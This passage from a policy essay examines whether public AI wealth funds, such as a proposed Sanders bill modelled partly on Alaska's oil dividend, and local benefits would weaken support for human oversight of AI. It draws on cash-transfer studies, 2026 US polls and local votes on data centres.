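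New cash payments have sometimes increased support for the government that introduced them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and they have defended it against leaders of both main parties. There is much less evidence that the dividend has made them more lenient towards oil companies. But a fund of AI shares could tie people's payments to the AI industry far more closely than Alaska's fund ties them to the oil industry.

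### Cash and political support in Uruguay and Mexico

In 2005, after a severe economic crisis, Uruguay's new government began making monthly payments to poor households under a programme called PANES. Officials scored households on how poor they were, and only those poor enough to pass a cut-off got the money. Households just on either side of the cut-off were about equally poor, so a large difference in their politics was probably due to the payments.

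*Government transfers and political support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) used this comparison and found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. The sample was 2,232 families, according to a summary in *How do transfer policies affect support for the Government?* (Ribeiro, 2020). An earlier version of the paper (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) put the effect at 21 to 28 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

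The payments lasted about two and a half years, and recipients still favoured the government after the payments ended. Fear of losing the money can't easily explain this, because it had already stopped. Manacorda and colleagues think that voters with little information use policies to work out what politicians are like. A family that gets help in a crisis may decide that the government is on its side and keep believing it after the help ends.

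PANES therefore suggests that people can credit a government for money that doesn't depend on their loyalty. It doesn't show that they would excuse anything in return, because the researchers asked which government people preferred, not whether they would accept weaker courts or fewer ways to appeal.

Researchers disagree about whether cash payments won votes for Mexico's ruling party. The Progresa programme paid poor families who kept their children in school and attended health clinics, whichever party they supported. For an evaluation, the government chose at random which of several hundred villages would join early. By the presidential election of 2000, the early villages had been receiving money for almost two years and the others for about six months. The political scientist Ana De La O estimated that joining early raised turnout by about 7 per cent and the ruling party's vote by about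 9 per cent. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera later reanalysed the programme with corrected data and found no effect on support for the ruling party. They also found none in a large experiment on Mexican health insurance.

Perhaps Uruguayans found it easier to credit their government because they were comparing a new government that had paid them with an old one that had not. Mexico's ruling party had been in power for decades, and it lost the 2000 election despite Progresa. Both programmes also paid only some households. When everyone gets the same payment, nobody is singled out for help, and after a few decades many people won't remember who introduced it.

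### How Alaska pays its dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, a state investment fund. The constitutional amendment, described in Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Proposition 2, Permanent Fund Amendment (1976)*, puts 25 per cent of the state's income from mineral royalties and leases into the fund. The state can invest this money and use the earnings, but it can't spend the principal.

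Part of the fund's earnings pays for the dividend, which goes to nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full year, including children. For over three decades, a formula in state law set the total payout at about half of the fund's average annual earnings over five years. Each recipient got $1,540 in 1998, $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A family of four therefore received over $13,000 in 2022 and $4,000 in 2025.

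### The 1999 vote and the 2016 cut

Low oil prices and falling production had left Alaska with a $1 billion deficit in a $2.3 billion budget by 1999, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Alaskans paid no state income tax or sales tax, and legislators had rejected an income tax and a higher petrol tax. They proposed spending some of the fund's earnings on public services. Under the plan, described in Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*, dividends would be at least $1,700 for two years, then drop to about $1,340 and grow with the fund.

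The governor, a Democrat, and most of the Republican-controlled legislature supported the plan. State senator Kim Elton's *Strange bedfellows start campaigning on advisory vote* (1999) described the yes campaign as the establishment side, with party leaders, former governors and the business community behind it. In September, 83 per cent of voters said no, by 153,996 to 30,994 (Ballotpedia, *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*). The vote wasn't binding, but a Reuters report in the Deseret News said politicians would have to write a new budget plan.

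Some people voted no for reasons beyond protecting their cheque. According to another newsletter from the campaign, published by Alaska Democrats, people also disagreed about whether the state had already cut its spending too much or too little, and some saw the dividend as their share of "Alaska, Inc." while others saw it as a freebie. People who think of themselves as shareholders have little reason to feel grateful to the government for paying them. They may watch it more closely, because they think it is handling their money.

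Politicians came to regard any threat to the dividend as "political suicide", according to *Establishment of the Alaska Permanent Fund*. In June 2016, however, Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half the money for that year's payments, reducing the total from $1.36 billion to $696 million. Each resident got $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend had to go through the normal budget process. The legislature then limited the state's annual draw from the fund's earnings to 5.25 per cent of the fund's average value. Since then, politicians have argued over the size of the dividend in every budget.

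Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, though he had other troubles by then. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to restore the full dividend, and in 2019 he wanted another advisory vote on it. The newspaper column *The wishful thinking of ballot measures* (Persily, 2019) compared the vote to asking 12-year-olds whether they wanted more candy or more homework. Yet the 2025 dividend was slightly smaller than Walker's reduced dividend, even before adjusting for inflation.

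Alaskans have defended the dividend strongly but have not been able to guarantee it. They could fight for it because they had elections, a free press and a court to hear their case. They did not have to give up any of these to receive the dividend, and it probably gave them another reason to use them.

### Are Alaskans easier on oil companies?

Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, a commentary for large investors, calls the dividend the "genius" of the Alaska model because households defend it. It predicts that a similar payment from AI would give the public "a reason to want the data centers to win". Alaska supports the point that households defend their cheques, but it is much weaker evidence that they would defend the industry, because people could defend a dividend without becoming any more willing to accept the industry that pays for it.

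Alaska's record on oil taxes is mixed. In 2007 it raised its tax on oil production sharply, and in 2008, when oil prices were high, it gave residents an extra $1,200 on top of their dividend. The legislature cut the tax in 2013. Opponents of the cut forced a referendum the next year, and voters kept it by about 53 to 47 per cent. In 2020 voters rejected a tax increase on the largest oil fields by about 58 to 42 per cent. Oil companies paid for most of the campaigning against higher taxes in both votes.

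The two referendums could be a sign of leniency, but there are other explanations. Oil provides many of Alaska's best-paid jobs and, for most of the dividend's history, has paid for most of the state's public services. Voters in Texas and North Dakota, which have no such dividend, also tend to elect politicians who support the oil industry. Nearly all Alaskans get the dividend, so there is no similar group without it for comparison. Nobody appears to have measured whether the dividend changed Alaskans' views of oil companies.

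The dividend also gives Alaskans little reason to oppose oil taxes. The production tax doesn't go into the fund, but the more it raises, the less the state needs to take from the dividend to pay for schools and roads. The fund invests around the world, so a bad year for Alaskan oil has little effect on its earnings. An Alaskan who cared only about her dividend might well vote for a higher oil tax, as long as it didn't drive the companies away.

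People who share in an industry's wealth may want the industry to earn more, or they may want the government to take more of what it earns. Alaska's extra $1,200 came from the government taking more. So whether an AI dividend makes people more lenient could depend on whether their payments rise with AI companies' profits or with the taxes those companies pay.

People who receive an unconditional payment still have something to lose. An Alaskan can call for an end to oil drilling and keep her dividend, but if most voters agree with her, everyone's dividend may eventually fall. No one can use the payment to silence individual critics, but it could affect how people vote on rules for the whole industry.

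### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who usually votes with the Democrats, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would create a government-owned investment fund that would own half of every large AI company in the country. According to Roll Call (2026), it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

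The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply the tax to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, which includes data centres, chips and other computing equipment, large AI models and advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. The AI company would then issue new shares to the government until the government held 50 per cent. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, halving each existing shareholder's stake. If some of its shares carried extra votes, the government would get half of those too.

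Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 per cent would total $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The summary cites Alaska's fund as a precedent.

The bill guarantees less than this suggests. It authorises Congress to spend about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, but Congress would have to approve the money and could use some of it for health care, education, housing or the environment instead of direct payments. Americans would have no legal right to a cheque, much as Alaskans have had none since the 2017 court ruling. Congress would also decide how to make the payments. The bill's stated purpose is to help "every man, woman and child", but nothing in it clearly stops a later Congress from attaching conditions.

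The source of the cash is also unclear. Fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits and pay shareholders little or nothing, and the bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to make its payments. The fund could sell some anyway or press companies to pay larger dividends, which would give it a reason to care about their profits.

The payment would be much smaller than the amounts people wanted in the surveys on elections. It would be about $1,030 a year, or $86 a month, whereas the average American in the 2025 survey would have needed about $7,500 a month in extra income to accept the loss of free elections. Even if people valued human oversight of AI only a tenth as much, $86 would be far too little to make up for its loss. But Alaskans fought over a few hundred dollars a year, so people can oppose a rule that would reduce their payment even when the payment is too small to persuade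 them to give up oversight.

### What the public's votes could do

Sanders wants the fund to give people power as well as money. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

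The commission would also put as many representatives on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in June, before releasing the bill, Sanders had promised the government equal representation on company boards. The representatives' job would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it cost the company money, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

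With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but it would need support from some private shareholders to pass its own. Shareholders rarely vote on when to release an AI model or how much to test it first, so the representatives on the board would be better able to influence those decisions.

In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". One clause of his bill could make this difficult, because it bans the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. The commission could press one company to delay a model, but that company might lose customers to its rivals. If the commission pressed all of them to delay together, they could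 argue that it was breaking the law.

Free-market critics agree that these powers would matter. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, complains that the bill creates a new regulatory system for AI as well as seizing property. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that putting the government in the boardroom could slow innovation and keep new products from consumers. Sanders would presumably accept some slowing, since that is one of his aims.

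But shareholder votes cover only part of human oversight. They would give political appointees some influence over the companies that build AI systems. The parents whose disabled son lost half his care hours need someone at the council to explain the decision and reverse it if it is wrong, and owning half of the company that built the model wouldn't provide that.

### A payment without votes

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. The passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* says that the fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, but does not mention giving them votes.

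The proposal left open where the fund's money would come from. According to Fortune (2026), companies would donate shares, and people in the industry expected them to give between 1 and 5 per cent. In July, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that OpenAI had discussed giving 5 per cent with the government. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, write that if six of the largest AI companies each gave 5 per cent, the shares would be worth about $800 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each American about $120. Hill and Menke consider both these donations and the Sanders plan too small for the country's needs.

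| | Alaska's dividend | Sanders bill | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fund holds | Investments around the world, bought with oil money | Half of each large AI company | Shares in AI companies and businesses that use AI |
| Yearly payment per person | $1,000 in 2025 | About $1,030, if all of it went on cheques | About $120, if six companies gave 5 per cent |
| Effect on payments if the industry lost value | Small | Large | Somewhere in between |
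| Public votes in the industry's companies | None through the dividend | Half, plus board seats | None mentioned |

The OpenAI figure assumes the same 5 per cent payout as the Sanders bill, which OpenAI has not promised.

The US government already owns shares in private companies but doesn't use them to control those companies. In 2025 it bought 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion and got no seat on the board. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals involving shares, or rights to acquire them, since President Trump's second term began. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump replied "I might" when asked whether the government would take stakes in the two AI companies. A stake like the one in Intel would give the government a financial interest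 in AI companies but little formal power over them. Citizens would receive money from it only if Congress created a payment.

For the companies, a fund without votes is the easier way to win public goodwill because they give up less control. If payments did make people more lenient, such a fund would also be more worrying than one with votes, because the public would gain an interest in the companies' success but no new way to restrain them. But a payment of $120 a year might barely change anyone's opinions.

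### What Americans told pollsters

A widely reported poll found that 69 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. That figure comes from only half of the 1,690 adults surveyed for Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). These 849 people read that "a Senator" had proposed the idea. The other 841 read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64 per cent of them supported it. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

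Republicans were more sensitive to the name. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of Republicans supported the plan when the name was left out and 48 per cent when it was included. 82 per cent of Democrats supported the plan when they didn't know whose it was.

Most of this support was mild. Only 21 per cent of those who didn't see Sanders's name strongly supported the plan, and the poll had no "unsure" option. The question described a fund "owned by the American public" and didn't mention possible effects on investment or pensions. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) notes objections to the wording and doubts about property rights. In another Verasight poll that month, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), people could select any policies they wanted from a list. An AI tax that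 would pay people a dividend was the most popular, but only 39.9 per cent chose it.

CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, ran a much larger survey with Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 economic policies. People read short arguments for and against a policy, then said whether they supported it, again with no undecided option. Supporters outnumbered opponents on 61 of the 79. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than the group that included public ownership, which suggests that many people would rather have help staying in work than a share of AI companies. CSAIP wants such policies adopted but warns that popular policies may not be the most effective.

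None of these polls suggests that people see payments as a substitute for oversight. In Verasight's survey of 1,690 adults, 81 per cent also wanted the government to be able to block an AI system that posed a risk. But nobody had to choose between payments and oversight. It would be more revealing to ask people whether they would still support a safety rule if it reduced their AI dividend by $100 a year. Some of them would need to have been receiving the dividend for several years already.

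### Would the government go easy on AI companies?

A government that depends on AI profits has a reason to avoid rules that reduce them, and a larger stake gives it a stronger reason. Abdullahi raises this conflict of interest when discussing OpenAI's 5 per cent stake, which would make the government part-owner of a company it is supposed to regulate.

If a new safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, the yearly payment under the Sanders bill would fall from about $1,030 to $927, and a family of four would lose over $400 a year. Under a plan where companies gave 5 per cent of their shares, the payment would fall by only about $12, and the same family would lose less than $50. Politicians who supported the law would have to explain the loss to voters, and AI companies would draw attention to it.

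Supporters of public ownership can reply that the government would not be impartial even without a fund. It already taxes AI companies' profits and their employees' wages, and politicians want credit for economic growth. The companies can also lobby against rules they dislike, whoever owns their shares. The Sanders fund would at least put people with a legal duty to promote public safety on the boards. The bill also bans using the fund to rescue a failing AI company.

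This is a good answer for the commission, but Congress would write the country's safety laws, and its members would have no duty to put safety ahead of their constituents' payments. They would also decide each year how much of the fund to pay out. If payments fell, the easiest response might be to loosen the rules on AI or choose commissioners who cared more about profits.

Alaska reduced its dependence on oil by investing oil revenue elsewhere. An AI fund could likewise sell AI shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, but the public would lose votes with each sale. Keeping the shares would preserve those votes but leave people's payments tied to AI companies. Windfall Trust, a research group quoted in the Financial Express, describes a related conflict between earning the best return for citizens and keeping influence over advanced AI. A fund could pursue both aims by holding a few special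 shares with strong voting rights and investing the rest of its money broadly. The Sanders bill doesn't do this, since it requires ordinary ownership in exact proportion to the shares that already exist.

Sanders seems willing to put safety first. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* notes that in March he proposed banning new data centres until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe. The institute, which favours free markets, finds it strange that he also expects his fund to be worth $7 trillion. The two plans do conflict, and the ban might be much harder to pass if the fund came first.

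Governments could also collect money from AI without owning any of it. *Position*, the paper in favour of taxing AI, proposes a token tax, which is a charge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies often charge customers by the token. A 10 per cent tax would raise 10 cents on $1 worth of tokens. The tax would apply to use by final customers, not to AI sold between businesses. Cloud computing companies would check the number of tokens from outside the model or, if that failed, apply a standard rate. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself.

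A government funded by token taxes would want people to use a lot of AI, but it would have less reason to care whether AI companies made large profits. Suppose a law required a human official to review every automated decision about care hours. The AI system would process about as many tokens as before, so the government would lose little tax revenue, although it would have to pay the officials. It would lose much more from a law that let people refuse AI altogether. A token tax would therefore make some forms of oversight easier to defend than others. Countries that use AI but have no large AI companies might also be able to collect such a tax, while a fund of domestic AI shares would raise very little there.

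If the government promised everyone a fixed amount from general taxation instead of a dividend from AI shares, nobody's cheque would shrink when a safety law hurt AI companies. Voters would then have less reason to oppose the law, though the finance ministry would still have to find the money.

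## American opinion on AI and data centres in late 2026

No American has yet received a payment from a public AI fund, but many already use AI services that cost them little or nothing. If such benefits make people less insistent on human control of AI, polls might show some sign of it, but by late 2026 they showed hardly any. Large majorities wanted AI to develop more slowly and under human control, and voters in dozens of towns restricted the data centres that run it. But most Americans expected fairly little from AI, so these results are evidence about the effect of small benefits rather than abundance.

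### Slower, and under human control

In a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, but the two parties' supporters gave human control similar priority.

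In a mid-September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances, but most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Their preference for slowing AI rather than stopping it suggests that they saw some benefit in it.

Many people who want more control don't expect to get it. In May, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His comment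 expresses resignation rather than consent, though it is only one man's view.

### Good for me, bad for society

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. Respondents were more positive about its effect on their own lives, which 50 per cent called good and 49 per cent called bad.

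That 8-point difference means at least 8 per cent of Americans think AI is good for them but not for society. The real share is higher if some people hold the opposite view. People in the first group can use AI every day and still vote to restrict it.

Two-thirds of respondents also said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. The published results don't show how many of the 50 per cent who said AI was good for them personally agreed, but at least about a third of them must have. Only about 34 per cent of all respondents did not want more regulation, so even if all of them were in that group, the remaining 16 percentage points would have wanted more.

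The results by party fit the idea that people who benefit demand less control.

| Group | AI is good for them personally | Government does too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 57% | 54% |
| Independents | 50% | 66% |
| Democrats | About 45% | 80% |

Party loyalty could explain the same pattern. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Republicans may both view AI more favourably and want less regulation because he does.

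The poll also found that 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This concern is mainly about dependence on AI rather than a loss of human oversight. A student who can't choose a course without asking a chatbot depends on it, but she can still ignore its advice. The parents whose son lost half his care hours face a loss of oversight, because they have no way to get the decision changed even though they can think for themselves.

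### Ratings that cost nothing

The AP-NORC respondents could have given every goal on the list the same rating, so, as in ordinary polls about democracy, they gave up nothing by calling human control extremely important. Only about half thought it highly important to promote technological innovation, so control does seem to rank higher. But respondents didn't have to say how much innovation they would give up for it.

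People can also mean many things by "human control". Theusch brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity. Someone can fear that without ever thinking about whether a human hears tax appeals.

In two 2025 polls, most respondents preferred careful AI development to fast development. In May, 77 per cent of respondents to the Axios Harris poll said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23 per cent preferred faster progress despite mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In December, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully to manage risks or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to the network's *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

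These questions are better than ratings, but the benefit in them was faster development, which most people would not notice losing. The Harris question also linked the faster option to mistakes, and the gain in the Fox question went to the country instead of the respondent. A harder question would be whether to keep a rule that a doctor must check an AI system's medical advice if the rule meant paying $30 a month for a service that would otherwise be free. None of the autumn polls seems to have included a question like that.

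### Do people who use AI mind less?

In the Fox poll, 48 per cent of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points in six months. But 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. Use and worry both grew, at least across the electorate as a whole.

Fox did not publish separate results for users and non-users, but its totals again allow a rough minimum. Only about 20 per cent of voters wanted rapid development, while 48 per cent used AI monthly. Even if everyone who wanted rapid development was a monthly user, the other monthly users, 28 per cent of voters, would still have preferred a careful approach. That is at least 58 per cent of users, allowing for rounding. In that extreme case every non-user would have wanted care too, so users may well be more relaxed than other people, but most of them still favour caution.

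Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly, yet their worry had risen by 13 points, almost twice the average. In the October poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 or over. Heavier use has not made young people comfortable with AI, although they may have other reasons to dislike it, such as its effect on entry-level jobs. In its May poll, however, CBS News found younger people somewhat less likely to expect job losses, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason.

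People can consistently use AI and want more control over it, because most current uses involve little loss of oversight. The most common purposes among monthly users in the Fox poll were research and learning, followed by asking questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can still go to a doctor. People seem more reluctant to hand over important choices. Before the November elections, 21 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, but only 10 per cent had used it or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. Americans' use of AI so far is therefore little evidence of whether they would give up an appeals process for something they valued.

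### $10,000 for every household in Hazle Township

Data centres are buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. In the October poll, 66 per cent of Americans opposed building new ones in the country and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community. Developers sometimes explicitly offer benefits to overcome this opposition, so data centres are a useful test of whether benefits can buy tolerance.

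The most direct offer came from NorthPoint Development, which wants to build up to 15 data centre buildings on 1,300 acres in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. In June 2026 it began sending letters offering $10,000 to each of about 4,500 households if local leaders approved the project, according to PhillyVoice's *A data center developer is offering $10,000 payments* (2026). The payments would total $45 million. The company also proposed up to $120 million over 15 years for schools, emergency services and other local needs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center developer offers $10,000 checks to 4,500 households*.

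The median household in Hazle earns about $60,000 a year, so the payment is worth two months' income. As with Alaska's dividend, supporters and opponents would get the same amount, but in Hazle nobody would get anything unless the township approved the project.

The Wall Street Journal interviewed residents and found few eager to accept the deal. Most said the money would help but that they still didn't want a data centre. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who lives near the site, said $10,000 wouldn't cover the fall in his property's value. A 5 per cent fall in the price of a $200,000 house would cancel out the whole payment. A larger offer might meet his objection, but other residents called the payment a bribe, and raising it might offend them more.

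It isn't clear that Fasnacht's house would lose value. In a National Association of Realtors study cited by PhillyVoice, home values rose by about 95 per cent over a decade in counties with at least ten data centres, compared with 64 per cent in counties with none. But developers may choose counties that are already growing, and the association's chief economist said the figures couldn't show what happens to a house next door to a data centre.

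Ed Parks, who lives beside the site, accused the developer of trying to "drive a wedge" between people like him and residents a couple of miles away, according to TechRadar's *AI data center developers offered every house in this town $10,000*. An equal payment favours the people who suffer least from the project, and they may outnumber those who suffer most. Welfare applicants could face the same problem if a majority accepted a faster automated system on their behalf.

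Residents have not voted on the offer, and those interviewed by newspapers are not a representative sample. The township had rejected the project on zoning grounds in 2025, before the letters went out, and NorthPoint lost a lawsuit over the decision. Officials then suspended data centre applications until January 2027 while they revised the zoning rules. The offer has not yet changed the outcome, but the township has not formally considered a new application since NorthPoint made it.

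### Harwood votes against more scrutiny

On 3 November, residents of Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 900 people, voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have added checks on large industrial projects (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The city would have needed an independent review of the technical information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence before it could approve a project. Because the measure would have given people ways to understand and challenge a decision, Harwood is a closer parallel to human oversight of AI than most disputes over data centres.

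The developer Applied Digital was already building a $3 billion data centre in Harwood. Residents had learned of the project less than a month before construction began, and the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. He expected $1.65 million in taxes from it by 2028, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center* gives this as an annual sum, six times what the town collected in 2024. If so, that is about $1,800 a year per resident. The company also expected to create at least 200 full-time jobs, and gave money to the fire department.

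The measure would not have applied to this project, but opponents argued it could still cost the town the money. Councilman Chris Higgins warned Applied Digital might try to remove its site from the city's boundaries and take the tax revenue with it, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*. The regional chamber of commerce claimed the measure would cost taxpayers between $300,000 and $544,000. So voters had reason to fear that even a modest check would drive benefits away.

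At least one resident weighed the deal and accepted it, which is consent in the sense used here, or close to it. Mark Kerkvliet, who has lived in Harwood for forty years, asked the local electricity cooperative whether the data centre would raise bills and learned that it wouldn't. He voted no because he thought the project was good for the town, not because he liked data centres or AI.

Other votes are harder to interpret. The mayor and the chamber campaigned against the measure, while its organiser, a software developer named Michael Swartz, paid for advertising himself. Supporters told the Minot Daily News (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026) that the opposing campaign had played a major role in the defeat. Swartz complained that the town had described the measure so badly on the ballot that "even I would've voted no". Some people may therefore have voted without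 knowing which checks they were turning down. Others may have thought scrutiny was pointless once construction had begun. Nobody appears to have surveyed the voters, so we can't tell from the result how many were consenting, resigned or unaware.

### Forty towns that chose limits

Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41 local measures that The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted in ten states, with Harwood the exception. Other trackers counted as many as 47 measures, with the same lopsided result. Many of the measures fell short of outright bans. Several applied only to data centres above a power threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days.

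Voters chose restrictions on data centres in all 18 Ohio communities with a measure on the ballot (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). Piqua voters banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta. The industry had argued that such projects bring jobs, investment and tax revenue. These votes took place where residents had organised against data centres, so they don't represent every American town.

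The ballot results suggest that much of the public's apparent passivity about AI is resignation. If people had been content with the bargain, they should not have voted for limits by such large majorities once they had a working way to object. But the measures were more about data centres than about AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 Americans in which 65 per cent opposed local data centres. Asked to explain their views, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment and 15 per cent their quality of life, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

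Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports that in August, between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans thought data centres were mostly good for local jobs or tax revenue, and similar shares thought they were mostly bad. Opinion had worsened since January. The share who thought data centres were bad for local tax revenue had risen from 12 to 21 per cent, and the share who thought they were bad for nearby residents' quality of life had risen from 30 to 49 per cent. People who lived near a data centre held much the same views as people who didn't, so any local benefits have not made the neighbours noticeably more tolerant.

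### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on the same day, and many of them had opposed data centres in their campaigns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) cites a figure of 56 per cent from NBC's exit poll, which may come from the same interviews, since American networks often share them. In another analysis of its exit polls, CBS News (2026) attributed the Democrats' win largely to inflation and voters' rejection of Trump's policies.

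Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. The August survey had found a similar link with voting intentions, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is only a correlation, and people who already favoured a Democratic candidate may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, and most of them still voted Republican. Similarly, Polish voters in Jacob's experiment kept supporting their own side despite disapproving of its conduct.

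Climate Power, which campaigns on climate policy, says a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in closely fought areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Independent polls before the election found that Americans trusted Democrats over Republicans to handle AI in general by much smaller margins, 26 to 19 per cent in the ABC poll and 23 to 21 per cent in the AP-NORC poll. The polls asked different questions of different groups, but Climate Power also has an interest in showing that opposing data centres wins votes, because it wants politicians to oppose them.

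In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after running advertisements that called him "the face of data centers in Ohio". A Republican campaign memo written before the vote described data centres as an anchor around Husted's neck. Brown's advertisements blamed one politician for an industry that many companies and councils had built. Voters in Piqua could assign blame more directly, because their commissioners had approved the project themselves.

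The ballot results probably overstate how readily people would defend human oversight inside public offices, because a data centre is a more obvious target for campaigners than a cut in care hours. A data centre also has neighbours who can organise against it, whereas families who lose the right to appeal to a human may live miles apart and never meet.

### Benefits at their present size

Americans did not think they were turning down great wealth. In the October poll, 34 per cent saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same as the 33 per cent who saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction. Only 20 per cent saw a big chance that it would make people more productive, and 13 per cent that it would create many new jobs.

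Opinion differs outside the United States. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies, 57 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones, and people in emerging economies also used it more. Perhaps people trust AI more where it helps them more, though these countries also differ in income, education and attitudes to government. Even so, 70 per cent of people across the whole survey thought AI needed regulation.

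In the United States, the benefits AI had delivered by late 2026 had not visibly reduced demands for human control of it. Other events may have hidden some effect, since the leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown that autumn. A free chatbot and the promise of local tax revenue are also much smaller benefits than an income that depends on AI, or than medical care that a family could not otherwise afford.

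## Taking AI away once people rely on it

Accepting a temporary loss of oversight would matter less if people could easily get it back. Hungarians tolerated a weakening of their political checks and then voted out the government responsible, although it took them sixteen years. American towns could restrict new data centres in 2026 without giving up anything they already had. Restricting AI systems that already treat patients and pay benefits would be harder, because people would have to give up services they rely on.

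So far AI has provided only small tests of this. Companies have withdrawn models that people were using, once under government orders, and OpenAI has paused work on future models. These episodes show that a company can switch off a model within a day and that some users will object. None involved a service whose human staff had already left.

### How often democracies recover

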